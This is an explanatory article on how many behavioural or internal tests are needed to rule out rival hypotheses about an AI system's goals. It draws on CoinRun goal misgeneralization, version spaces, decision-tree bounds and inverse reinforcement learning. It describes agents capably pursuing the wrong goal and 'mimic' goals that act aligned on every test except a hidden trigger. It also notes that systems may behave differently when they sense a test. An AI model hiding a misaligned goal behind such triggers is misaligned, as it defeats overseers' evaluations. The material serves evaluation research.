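# How many tests it takes to rule out rival hypotheses about an AI system's goals

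## What is a rival goal hypothesis, and what does a test do to it?

Developers train an AI system by rewarding or correcting what it does on a set of tasks. A system that does well in training may be pursuing the goal its developers intended, or some other goal that calls for the same behaviour on all of those tasks. Its training record fits both goals equally well. To find out which goal it has, researchers must put the system into new situations or examine the network itself, and rule out the goals that don't fit what they find. Learning theorists, statisticians and AI safety researchers have all studied how many observations this takes, mostly under different names.

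A *goal hypothesis* is a claim about what a system pursues that is specific enough to predict its behaviour or internal state in at least some situations. "It wants to be helpful" hardly qualifies until someone spells out what a system with that goal would do in a given case. The *goal space* is the set of N goal hypotheses under consideration. The rivals are all the hypotheses in that set except the intended goal.

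### The coin and the right-hand wall

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, gets past obstacles that kill it on contact, and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level, so a tester can repeat any level as often as necessary.

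In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a version of this game by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random reachable places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward was not at fault, because an agent received it if and only if it took the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses. On the training levels, the goals "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior.

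A test is *discriminating* if at least two of the remaining hypotheses predict different answers to it. No training level in this experiment discriminated between "get the coin" and "go right", but a single level with the coin moved does.

Training is itself a series of tests, and whether it rules out "go right" depends on how many levels distinguish that goal from the true one and how close to optimal a policy must be. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that is optimal for the wrong goal on every level loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing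 level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, the wrong goal can survive, though this does not show that it usually will. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more reliably.

A test like this reveals little about an agent's goal if the agent dies halfway through the level, though it does reveal something about its skill. Langosco and colleagues therefore separate failures of capability from cases where the agent capably pursues the wrong goal. An agent that ignores the coin can also spoil the test by hitting it accidentally, so they estimated how often that would happen.

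### Behavioural and internal tests

Moving the coin is a *behavioural test* because the tester uses only the system's outputs. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the term in essentially the same way, as a finite procedure whose outcome depends only on observable behaviour. An *internal test* reads or alters the network's weights (the numbers set during training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while running).

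Each agent in the CoinRun experiment had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates guide the actor's learning. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

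So far this agrees with the behaviour, but further checks pointed to a third goal, "go to the end wall", which differs slightly from "go right". To tell the two apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Someone who had examined only the critic would have picked the wrong hypothesis about what the agent does. An internal test gives evidence about the component it examines, and how that component relates to the system's behaviour needs separate evidence.

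### Striking out rows

A fourth hypothesis is "get the coin, except on level 4,817", where the agent leaves the coin alone. We assume that level 4,817 was not a training level, since training could otherwise have penalised the lapse. The hypothesis is contrived, but it fits the training record as well as the others do, and a test that moves the coin on some other level does not rule it out. Level 4,817 is its *trigger*, the situation in which it predicts misaligned behaviour. If the tester can run every test except the trigger, it is a *mimic hypothesis*, a misaligned goal that predicts aligned behaviour on every test the tester can run.

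The table gives each hypothesis's prediction on four tests. The third test adapts the permeable wall by putting the coin behind it, so that every test has the same two possible answers.

| Goal hypothesis | Test 1: ordinary level, coin at the right end | Test 2: coin moved off the direct path | Test 3: coin behind a permeable end wall | Test 4: level 4,817, coin at the right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
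| Get the coin | coin | coin | coin | coin |
| Go right | coin | no coin | coin | coin |
| Go to the end wall | coin | no coin | no coin | coin |
| Get the coin, except on level 4,817 | coin | coin | coin | no coin |

Suppose an agent takes the coin in test 1. All four hypotheses predicted that, so all four remain. If it also takes the coin in test 2, that rules out "go right" and "go to the end wall". Test 3 could have separated some of the four hypotheses at the start, but the remaining two predict the same result, so running it now would be a waste of time. They predict different results for test 4, on level 4,817. If the agent takes the coin there, only "get the coin" remains.

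In the actual experiment, the agents did the opposite at test 2 and left the coin, which rules out the hypotheses in the first and last rows. They also ran through the permeable wall, which rules out "go to the end wall".

The rows left at any point are the *surviving hypotheses*, those consistent with every answer so far. In learning theory, this set is the version space. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) defines it as all hypotheses h in the class for which h(x) = y on every example x with label y. The same definition applies here, with tests as the examples and answers as the labels. The order of the tests in a given batch affects only how soon the tester can stop, not which rows survive the whole batch.

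Striking out whole rows assumes that each hypothesis predicts one definite answer. Real agents are less predictable, so the graded version reweights hypotheses instead of eliminating them. In the formula that Langosco and colleagues use, a goal's weight after an observed run is proportional to its weight before the run times the probability that an agent with that goal would have produced the run. A goal that makes the run very unlikely loses most of its weight, but its weight doesn't reach zero. They acknowledge that a sensible starting weight for every possible goal is hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

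### Verification and identification

A tester may want to know which goal the system has, or only whether it has an acceptable one. *Identification* means testing until only one hypothesis, or one class of equivalent hypotheses, survives. *Verification* means testing only whether the system is aligned, not which other goal it has if it is misaligned. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares verification to a driving test, in which every candidate answers the same short set of questions and either passes or fails.

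To verify, the tester needs a set of tests on which every misaligned row differs from the aligned row at least once. In the table, test 2 exposes "go right" and "go to the end wall", and test 4 exposes the exception on level 4,817. Those two tests are enough, and no single test is. This is a covering problem, in which the misaligned rows are the objects to cover and each test covers the rows it exposes. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, proved the equivalence for a teacher who must choose examples so that only one concept fits them all. With N concepts, there are N − 1 objects to cover. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case, but a greedy tester, who keeps adding the test that exposes the most remaining rivals, uses a number of tests within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

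The table has only one aligned row, which makes it simpler than most real cases. Brown and colleagues count a system as aligned if every policy that is optimal for its own reward function is also optimal for the human's, so a system can be aligned even if the two reward functions differ. A goal space may therefore contain many aligned rows. A verifying set has to separate each of them from every misaligned row, but it need not separate the aligned rows from one another.

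Identification requires more, because every pair of rows must differ on at least one test. Tests 2 and 4 together are not enough, since "go right" and "go to the end wall" give the same answers to both. Only test 3 distinguishes those two. Only test 2 distinguishes "get the coin" from "go right", and only test 4 distinguishes "get the coin" from its near-copy, so a fixed list has to contain all three tests. *AutoGrable* (2026), a paper on representing data tables as graphs, gives a short proof that this is again a covering problem, but with pairs of hypotheses as the things to cover. The number of pairs rises from six with four hypotheses to 499,500 with a thousand.

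The number of tests needed grows more slowly than the number of pairs. *Tight (Double) Exponential Bounds for Identification Problems* (Chakraborty, Foucaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the limits for tests with two possible answers. A fixed list that separates N items needs at least log₂ N tests, because k tests allow only 2^k patterns of answers and each item needs its own. If the available tests can separate the items at all, a list never needs more than N − 1 of them, by a theorem of the mathematician J. A. Bondy. For four hypotheses the limits are two and three, so the table needs as many tests as any table of its size can. For a thousand they are ten and 999, so the limits alone leave a wide range for the number of tests needed to separate hypotheses about an AI system's goals.

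A tester who chooses each test after seeing the last result can do better. The tester starts with test 2, then runs test 4 if the agent takes the coin and test 3 if it doesn't. Either way, two tests single out one of the four rows.

Any list of tests that identifies a system's goal also verifies whether that goal is the aligned one, so verification never needs more tests than identification and can need far fewer. If the aligned goal predicts one answer in some situation and every rival predicts the other, a single test is enough for verification, however many rivals there are. But when a system fails verification, the tester knows that something is wrong and may have little idea what the system's goal is.

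### Rows that no behavioural test can separate

If two rows agree in every possible column, no behavioural test can distinguish their hypotheses. This is often harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they make the same behaviour optimal in every environment with the same states. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change what the agent does. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh consider it irrelevant to distinguish such functions, and for predicting behaviour they are surely right. It therefore makes sense to count each class of equivalent hypotheses once in N.

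Two rows may instead agree only on the tests that the tester can run. This kind of equivalence matters whenever the system will meet situations that the tester could not stage. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for any reward function there is another that no data from the training environment can distinguish from it, and that may assign any value to an action whose consequences are different in deployment. Santos-Grueiro makes a similar point about language models, that equivalence under one evaluation regime does not imply equivalence outside it, especially when the system can pick up signs of a test.

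Even complete agreement in behaviour can matter if somebody is going to change the system. Picture two CoinRun agents with identical actors, one with a critic that values the coin and one with a critic that values the wall. They play every level alike, and a person who only wants to run them as they are can ignore the difference. Under further training they may drift apart, because the critic steers what the actor learns next. An internal test could tell them apart beforehand. (One could also count a spell of retraining as a behavioural test, though an expensive one.)

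The discussion so far takes the rows of the table as given, but testing alone cannot supply them. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, recounts a result that Edward Moore proved in 1956 about machines with finitely many internal states. For any finite experiment on such a machine, there are other machines that would have produced the same results but that some further experiment could distinguish from the original. "Get the coin, except on level 4,817" is such an alternative for any series of tests that skips level 4,817. If a tester runs that level, the same hypothesis about some other untested level takes its place. Fields adds that people can still assume a limited set of possibilities and reason from there, as scientists ordinarily do, but that observation cannot prove the set is complete. A tester who wants a finite count must therefore use other grounds, such as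 what the training process could plausibly have produced, to decide which goals belong in the goal space.

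## When do a few tests eliminate a very large number of goals?

When a typical yes/no test rules out a good share of the remaining hypotheses, narrowing a thousand hypotheses to one takes much closer to ten tests than to 999. The number of tests then grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so even an enormous goal space can take a manageable number of tests.

### Halving the survivors

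Suppose an AI agent follows a rule unless breaking it would earn at least x dollars, where x is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000. Each value of x is a separate hypothesis about the agent's goal, so the number of hypotheses, N, is a million. The tester stages a situation in which breaking the rule would earn $500,000. If the agent breaks the rule, x is 500,000 or less, and if it doesn't, x is higher, so either result eliminates half the hypotheses. The next test halves the remaining 500,000. After n tests, about N/2ⁿ hypotheses remain, so it takes about log₂ N tests to get down to one. A million hypotheses require 20 tests, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and doubling the number of hypotheses adds only one more test.

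No cleverer plan can do better in the worst case. As with a fixed list, each hypothesis needs its own sequence of answers, and n tests with r possible answers each allow at most rⁿ sequences. Choosing each test in the light of earlier answers doesn't raise that number, because a test still splits each sequence so far into at most r continuations. So n must be at least the logarithm of N to base r. For a million hypotheses that means 20 tests with two possible answers, ten with four, or six with ten. Averaging over lucky and unlucky cases doesn't help. With N equally likely hypotheses, as Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, point out, the expected number of yes/no tests is also at least log₂ N. (All this concerns identification, since verification can take fewer tests.)

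Tests don't have to split the remaining hypotheses exactly in half, and real ones seldom do. Suppose there are N hypotheses and every test leaves at most a share λ of those remaining, whatever the answer. Then at most Nλⁿ remain after n tests, so the tester needs at most log N / log(1/λ) tests, rounded up, to leave no more than one. If each test is guaranteed to remove only a tenth of the remaining hypotheses (λ = 0.9), a million hypotheses take at most 132 tests.

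The rule-breaking agent is an easy case because its hypotheses can be ordered by price. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives two conditions that can replace this ordering. First, there must be some mixture of tests on which every hypothesis predicts "yes" and "no" about equally often. Second, a chain of tests must connect any two tests, with only a few hypotheses changing their prediction at each step. If most surviving hypotheses predict "yes" on one test and "no" on another, the majority must flip somewhere along the chain between them. Because only a few predictions change at each step, the split near the flip is close to even, and a test there eliminates nearly half the survivors whichever way it comes out. In the best case, with a perfectly even mixture and one change per step, Nowak's theorem guarantees that each test leaves at most two-thirds of the survivors,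 so a million hypotheses take at most 35 tests.

The halving argument also works for an observer who can't choose the tests, but it then limits the number of mistakes instead of the number of tests. The observer predicts each of the system's actions by a majority vote of the surviving hypotheses, then discards the hypotheses that were wrong. Every wrong prediction removes at least half of the survivors, so the observer makes at most log₂ N mistakes (Sharma and Murthy, 2019, *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class*). An observer who follows one arbitrary survivor at a time can make up to N − 1 mistakes. For a million hypotheses, the limits are 19 mistakes with majority voting and 999,999 without it. However, the argument doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so the last one might come years after deployment and be disastrous.

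### Drawing tests at random

Many evaluations draw prompts or scenarios from a large pool without searching for the best one. How well these tests rule out a given wrong hypothesis depends on the exposure rate p, the chance that the system's answer on one randomly drawn test differs from the answer the hypothesis predicted.

Suppose that every wrong hypothesis has an exposure rate of at least p and that the draws are independent. A given wrong hypothesis survives one test with probability at most 1 − p, and n tests with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−pn). There are fewer than N wrong hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them survives is below N·e^(−pn). (Adding up the individual chances overstates the total when hypotheses tend to survive together, but it never understates it.) Setting N·e^(−pn) equal to δ, the failure probability that the tester accepts,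 and solving for n gives

n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / p.

This many tests are always enough. For δ = 0.01 the formula gives the following numbers.

| Number of hypotheses N | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 116 | 11,513 | 11.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 185 | 18,421 | 18.4 million |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 323 | 32,237 | 32.2 million |

Going from a million hypotheses to a trillion raises the number of tests needed by about three-quarters, while making exposures a hundred times rarer multiplies it by a hundred. When p is one in a million, ruling out a single rival with 99% confidence takes 4.6 million random tests, and ruling out a million such rivals takes only four times as many. In this setting at least, an evaluator therefore has more reason to worry about how rarely tests expose a rival than about how many possible goals there are.

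In verification, the number of tests needed can be independent of N, the number of candidate goals, because the system being tested has only one goal. If that goal is misaligned and has an exposure rate of at least p, the system passes n tests with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, 44 tests are enough to bring this probability below δ = 0.01.

Choosing tests well can also make up for a tiny exposure rate. Suppose the rule-breaking agent's x is 500,000. The rival hypothesis that x is 500,001 gives a different prediction only when the offer is exactly $500,000, so an offer drawn at random from the million possible ones has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it. Pinning x down with 99% confidence would take about 5.3 million random offers, but only 20 if the tester chooses each offer to halve the remaining range.

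### Choosing the next test

Finding the best plan is NP-hard for a tester who adapts to the answers too, so testers usually settle for a greedy rule. The simplest rule is to pick the test that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, allow for tests with different costs and many possible answers, and for hypotheses with different prior probabilities. Their rule picks the test that eliminates the most hypotheses, in expectation, per unit of cost. They proved that its expected total cost is at most 8(1 + ln N) times that of the best plan.

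For N equally likely hypotheses, Al-Thani and colleagues had already shown that a greedy rule stays within 4(1 + ln(N − 1)) times the best expected cost. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, picks tests in groups that together split the remaining hypotheses into small enough subsets. This keeps the cost within 3.65 log₂ N times the optimum for the worst-case hypothesis and 7.3 log₂ N times the optimum on average.

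For a million hypotheses, Al-Thani and colleagues' factor is about 59, so if the best plan took 20 tests on average, their theorem would still allow an average of nearly 1,200. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a factor better than ln N in general. The guarantee is somewhat better when the hypotheses are equally likely, the tests cost the same and each test has a fixed number of answers. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) proves that the greedy rule is then within a factor of order log N / log log N of the best plan.

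Greedy choice can do much better in practice than its guarantee. Al-Thani and colleagues used it to identify toxins by asking about symptoms, with a medical database that lists 415 toxins and 79 symptoms. They filled in unknown entries at random and removed duplicates, which left 405 distinct toxins in one version of the data. The greedy rule identified a toxin in about 8.7 questions on average, the fewest that any set of yes/no questions could achieve. When they kept only 15 randomly chosen symptoms to make good questions scarcer, the average was still at most 4% above the theoretical minimum. These results may not carry over to goals, because this database happens to contain many balanced questions and a set of goals might not.

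These factors are relative to the best plan available, so the greedy rule still needs many tests if the best plan is itself very long. The tester must also know what every hypothesis predicts on every candidate test. Although the number of tests is logarithmic in N, the work of choosing each one in Nowak's version grows with N times the number of distinct tests. With a million hypotheses and ten thousand candidate tests, that is ten billion predictions before the system has answered anything.

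### When the answers are noisy

An AI agent may follow a rule on one run and break it on the next. Suppose each answer is independently wrong with probability 0.1. A tester could repeat each of the 20 price questions 11 times and take the majority answer. This takes 220 tests and gets all 20 right with a probability above 99%.

Keeping a weight for every hypothesis takes fewer tests. In Nowak's version, after each answer, the tester multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that predicted the answer by 1 − β and the weight of every other hypothesis by β, where β is a number between the error rate and one half. The tester then rescales the weights to add up to one and chooses a next test that divides the weighted predictions as evenly as possible. A wrong answer lowers the weight of the true hypothesis, but later answers can raise it again.

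For hypotheses in order, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) quotes a bound that Burnashev and Zigangirov proved in 1974. With a million hypotheses, an error rate of 10% and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 56 tests on average. An answer with that error rate carries only about 0.53 bits of information instead of one, which by itself multiplies the log₂ N part of the count by 1.88. Without an ordering, the guarantees are weaker. Nowak proved that, in the best case of the two conditions above, a slightly randomised version of the weighting method picks the wrong hypothesis with probability at most N·e^(−cn), where c depends on the error rate and β. At a 10% error rate, the best value of c is 0.1, and the formula gives 185 tests, the same number as for error-free random tests with p = 0.1.

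Repeating a test helps only if the errors are independent. A language model that always picks its most probable next word will usually repeat the same odd answer to the same prompt. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) studies this kind of persistent noise. A hypothesis may predict "yes", "no" or a random answer on a given test, and repeating the test gives the same answer. The tester can't average out the noise, so they must find other tests that separate the same hypotheses. The paper therefore assumes that the full set of tests would identify the true hypothesis whatever the random answers were.

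Hypotheses can also predict probabilities. If one predicts that a system misbehaves in 1% of cases and another predicts 2%, no single answer rules out either. Abraham Wald's theory of sequential tests, in which the tester stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, covers this case. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) restates the result that the number of observations needed is about ln(1/δ) divided by the divergence between the hypotheses. The divergence is the average evidence from one observation, measured as the logarithm of how many times more probable the observation is under the true hypothesis than under its rival. It has the same role here as p has for error-free answers. If the two rates are 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76 and the formula gives about three observations at δ = 0.01. If they are 1% and 2% and the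 lower one is true, the divergence is about 0.003 and the tester needs nearly 1,500 observations.

In 1959 Herman Chernoff extended the theory to testers who choose their experiments. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, describe his rule, which is to find the hypothesis that currently looks most likely and run the experiment that best distinguishes it from its alternatives. The rule is close to optimal when the tester wants extreme confidence, but it doesn't account for the number of hypotheses. Early on, the leading hypothesis is probably wrong, and experiments designed to check it may do little to sort out the rest. *Information-Directed Random Walk for Rare Event Detection in Hierarchical Processes* (2016) reports that, in a search for one abnormal process among many, Chernoff's rule needs a number of samples proportional to the size of the search space.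 Naghshvar and Javidi wait until one hypothesis reaches a set level of confidence before checking it, and under a technical condition one of their rules brings the number of samples back to the order of log N.

Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Elimination in Active Hypothesis Testing*, also remove a rival once the evidence against it passes a threshold, then direct the remaining tests at the remaining rivals. A lower threshold speeds up testing but raises the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. But elimination doesn't change the main term in the expected number of tests. That number is still at least ln(1/δ) divided by the best rate at which any mixture of tests can separate the true hypothesis from its closest rival.

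### How many goals are there?

The logarithm of N might be 7 or 16 trillion, depending on what one counts as a possible goal.

The largest count treats every possible setting of the network's parameters as a separate goal. A trillion 16-bit parameters hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so a network of a given design can have at most 2 to that power different behaviours. N is therefore finite, but even if each test ruled out half the remaining goals, finding the right one would take 16 trillion tests, or about 500 years at a thousand tests a second.

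We can instead count goals by their descriptions. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most L bits, so fewer than 2^(L+1) goals can be described in that length. A sentence of 125 characters, at eight bits each, takes 1,000 bits. If each test rules out half the remaining goals, at most 1,001 tests are needed to single out one goal among those that can be described in such a sentence. This count is much smaller because it leaves out every goal without a short description, and nobody has shown that training produces only goals with short descriptions.

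If the system maximises a weighted sum of k known features, and each weight can take g values, there are gᵏ candidate goals. With ten features and a hundred values for each weight, the number of candidates, N, is 10²⁰. Doubling the number of values for each weight multiplies N by 1,024, but adds only ten tests if each test rules out half of the remaining goals. N can also be much smaller. For example, experts might list a hundred goals that the training process could plausibly have produced.

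| Goal space | Tests if each one halves the survivors | Random tests at p = 0.1, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert list of 100 goals | 7 | 93 |
| Grid of 10 weights with 100 values each | 67 | 507 |
| Goals describable in at most 1,000 bits | 1,001 | about 7,000 |
| All settings of a trillion 16-bit parameters | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

A short list of hypotheses takes few tests to narrow down, but it may not contain the true goal. If it doesn't, halving the list still leaves one hypothesis, which is wrong. Nowak's safeguard is to spend a third of the tests on chosen cases and a third on random ones, and take the best hypothesis from each. The last third goes to cases where those two disagree, to decide between them. With n tests in total, the winner's expected error rate is at most √(3/n) above that of the better candidate, which is one percentage point for 30,000 tests. But the error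 rate is an average over random cases, so a hypothesis that is wrong only about very rare situations can still win.

Some goal spaces are infinite. If x could be any amount, including fractions of a cent, there would be infinitely many rule-breaking agents. One solution is to merge goals that disagree on less than some small share ε of situations. Nowak gives the example of hypotheses that divide a d-dimensional space in two with a flat boundary. There are infinitely many of these, but a finite set comes within ε of all of them, and its log N is at most a constant times d·log(1/ε). However, this method would also merge "get the coin" with "get the coin, except on level 4,817", because they disagree on only one level of the game. Merging two goals is safe only if the difference between them would do little harm, no matter how rarely it appears.

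The other remedy is to weight the hypotheses by a prior. Give each one a probability, with a total of one, and let w be the probability of the true hypothesis. The wrong hypotheses start with a total weight of 1 − w. After n random tests, the expected weight of those that survive is at most (1 − w)·e^(−pn), while the true hypothesis keeps all of its weight. The expected ratio of wrong to right is therefore below e^(−pn)/w, which reaches δ when

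n = (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / p.

This is the earlier formula with 1/w in place of N. If the true goal starts with a probability of one in a million, 185 tests at p = 0.1 bring the expected odds against it down to 1 to 100, even if it has infinitely many rivals. The tester must still choose the prior, and giving the true goal far too low a probability increases the number of tests needed. That number grows slowly, though, since a prior probability a thousand times smaller adds only 69 or 70 tests.

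One test can rule out infinitely many goals. When the agent breaks the rule for $500,000, that answer eliminates every threshold above $500,000. A common objection says that elimination can never make progress because infinitely many goals fit any finite record of good behaviour. This is wrong in general, but it does hold for some goals, such as the family "get the coin, except on level n", with one member for every level. The more levels the game has, the smaller each member's exposure rate p. If the number of levels is unlimited, p has no positive lower bound and the formula gives no finite number of tests. If mimic hypotheses have a total prior probability of m, the true goal has a prior probability of w, and the system really is aligned, the odds between the mimics and the true goal stay at m to w through every test the tester can run.

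The logarithmic result therefore assumes either that a reasonably balanced test exists at each stage and the tester can find it, or that every rival's exposure rate is above some floor p. Having a finite number of rivals guarantees neither. *Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2015) notes that in some pathological cases even the best strategy has to query every case. The floor depends on the pool of tests as well as on the goals, because drawing more tests from situations near a suspected trigger raises the exposure rate of goals with that trigger. To rely on the random-test formula, a developer has to argue that training could not plausibly have produced a goal that tests from that pool would expose at a rate below p.

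## How few questions suffice when the system maximises a known kind of reward?

Very few tests can suffice if the developer assumes that the system maximises a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of its environment. A rational system follows a policy that earns as much total reward as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less. Inverse reinforcement learning infers which reward functions would explain an observed policy.

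Watching an agent in a single environment rarely shows which reward it is maximising. If it walks from A to B, it may like B or dislike A, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. The best results therefore come from watching the same agent in several environments.

### Identifying a reward by designing environments

Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can build any environment on a fixed set of d states. Each experiment reveals the agent's complete policy in one environment, meaning the action it would take in every state. If rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the experimenter can find every state's reward to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε) experiments.

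The experimenter first finds the best state. They pair off the d states and give the agent two actions in each state, one that stays put and one that moves to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two has at least as much reward as the other. One environment has room for all d/2 pairs, so each experiment eliminates half the candidates, and about log₂ d experiments leave only one. The same procedure finds the worst state.

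In the remaining experiments, the agent chooses, in each of the other states, between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and to the worst state otherwise. If the agent stays, the state's reward is at least q, and if it gambles, the reward is at most q. The experimenter adjusts q separately for each state, so each experiment halves the uncertainty about all their rewards. With a thousand states and ε = 0.001, the procedure takes about 30 experiments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten for the gambles.

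So few experiments can suffice because each one can provide as much information as a thousand yes/no tests. An experiment reveals the agent's policy, and with two actions in each of a thousand states, there are 2^1,000 possible policies. With a thousand possible reward values in each state, there are about 2^10,000 reward functions, whereas 30 yes/no tests can separate only 2^30 hypotheses. The procedure uses about 12,000 of the agent's individual choices.

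Some ambiguity remains after any number of experiments. Shifted or rescaled versions of a reward can't be told apart, which is harmless, but a constant reward is more of a problem. An agent that gets the same reward in every state has no reason to prefer any action, so it may act exactly as it would under some other reward. Amin and Singh therefore guarantee the right answer only if the agent's reward isn't constant.

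Few experimenters can rearrange an environment at will, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the experimenter used a single maze, the largest error in any cell's estimated reward was above 5 on average, even for the best of the mazes and settings they tried. A greedy experimenter, who picked each maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, reduced this error to 0.27 after 25 mazes. With randomly generated mazes, the error was still 0.97 at best, a level the greedy experimenter had reached after 16 mazes.

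### Agents that choose with some randomness

An agent that sometimes picks a worse action can reveal more about its goals than one that always picks the best. If it picks better actions more often, and the experimenter knows exactly how its choice probabilities depend on the difference in value, those probabilities show how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, as well as which one it prefers.

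Even so, one environment leaves the reward open. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. In the simplest version, the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

explains the policy perfectly for any function v, where γ is the discount factor and E denotes an average over the possible next states. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, this leaves one free number for every state. A second environment can remove that freedom. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant.

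That result assumes the exact probabilities are known, but no finite number of observations can determine them exactly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a learner can do with limited samples. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then asks for demonstrations wherever it expects to gain the most information. After n rounds, a policy based on the estimated reward falls short of the best possible by roughly 1/n, even in the available environment where it does worst. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although the paper's bound on the length of the initial cycling does. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

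Halving this shortfall takes about twice as many rounds, while Amin and Singh's experimenter can halve the uncertainty about the reward with one extra experiment. The two errors measure different things, but the comparison gives an idea of how much the logarithmic count depends on seeing a complete policy without sampling noise.

### Checking a reward against half-spaces

Brown and colleagues set out to verify alignment without recovering the reward. They assume that the human and the robot describe states by the same k features, and that each one's reward is a weighted sum of those features. In any given state, the human's weights make some actions optimal and others not. Take an optimal action a and a suboptimal action b. Let Φ(a) be the discounted feature totals that result from taking a and then following the human's optimal policy, and let Φ(b) be the same for b. If w stands for the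 robot's weights, the test requires that

w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0.

Each such condition places w in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Brown and colleagues proved that a rational robot is aligned if its weights lie in all of these half-spaces.

Suppose that a delivery robot gets w₁ for each road cell it crosses and w₂ for each lawn cell. It has only two decisions to make, and we ignore discounting. From the depot it can cross four road cells or two lawn cells, and from the gate it can cross six road cells or one lawn cell. The human's weights are −1 for road and −3 for lawn. The human therefore wants it to take the road from the depot (−4 against −6) and the lawn from the gate (−3 against −6). The two half-spaces are

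4w₁ > 2w₂ and w₂ > 6w₁.

Together they require that 6w₁ < w₂ < 2w₁, which is possible only if w₁ is negative. If a road cell has weight −1, a lawn cell must have a weight between −6 and −2. A robot with weights (−1, −5) passes, although it penalises lawn cells more than the human does. A robot with weights (−1, −1) fails because it would cut across the lawn from the depot, and one with weights (−1, −8) fails because it would take the long way round from the gate.

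An extra decision doesn't always add a new condition. A choice between three road cells and two lawn cells would give the condition w₂ < 1.5w₁, but this already follows from the other two conditions, so the tester can leave it out. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and remove such redundant conditions.

The number of queries depends on what the robot can report. If it can state its weights, one query is enough. If it can state its reward for any chosen state, the tester needs at most k queries, because k independent equations determine the k weights. In the example, the tester asks about one road cell and one lawn cell, then checks the two inequalities. If the robot can only report how much total reward it expects from a state or an action, the tester needs at most k(b + 1) queries, where b is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

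The tester can also ask whether the robot would rather cross four road cells or two lawn cells, and whether it would rather cross one lawn cell or six road cells. If it answers both correctly, w lies between the two boundaries, so two yes/no questions rule out infinitely many misaligned weightings. The answers don't reveal the robot's exact weights, but verification doesn't require them.

### Two queries for infinitely many environments

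The half-spaces above are specific to one environment. Brown and colleagues also proved that two queries can verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward, even if the actions, transitions and discount factor differ. Each of these queries involves building an environment and getting the robot's complete policy in it.

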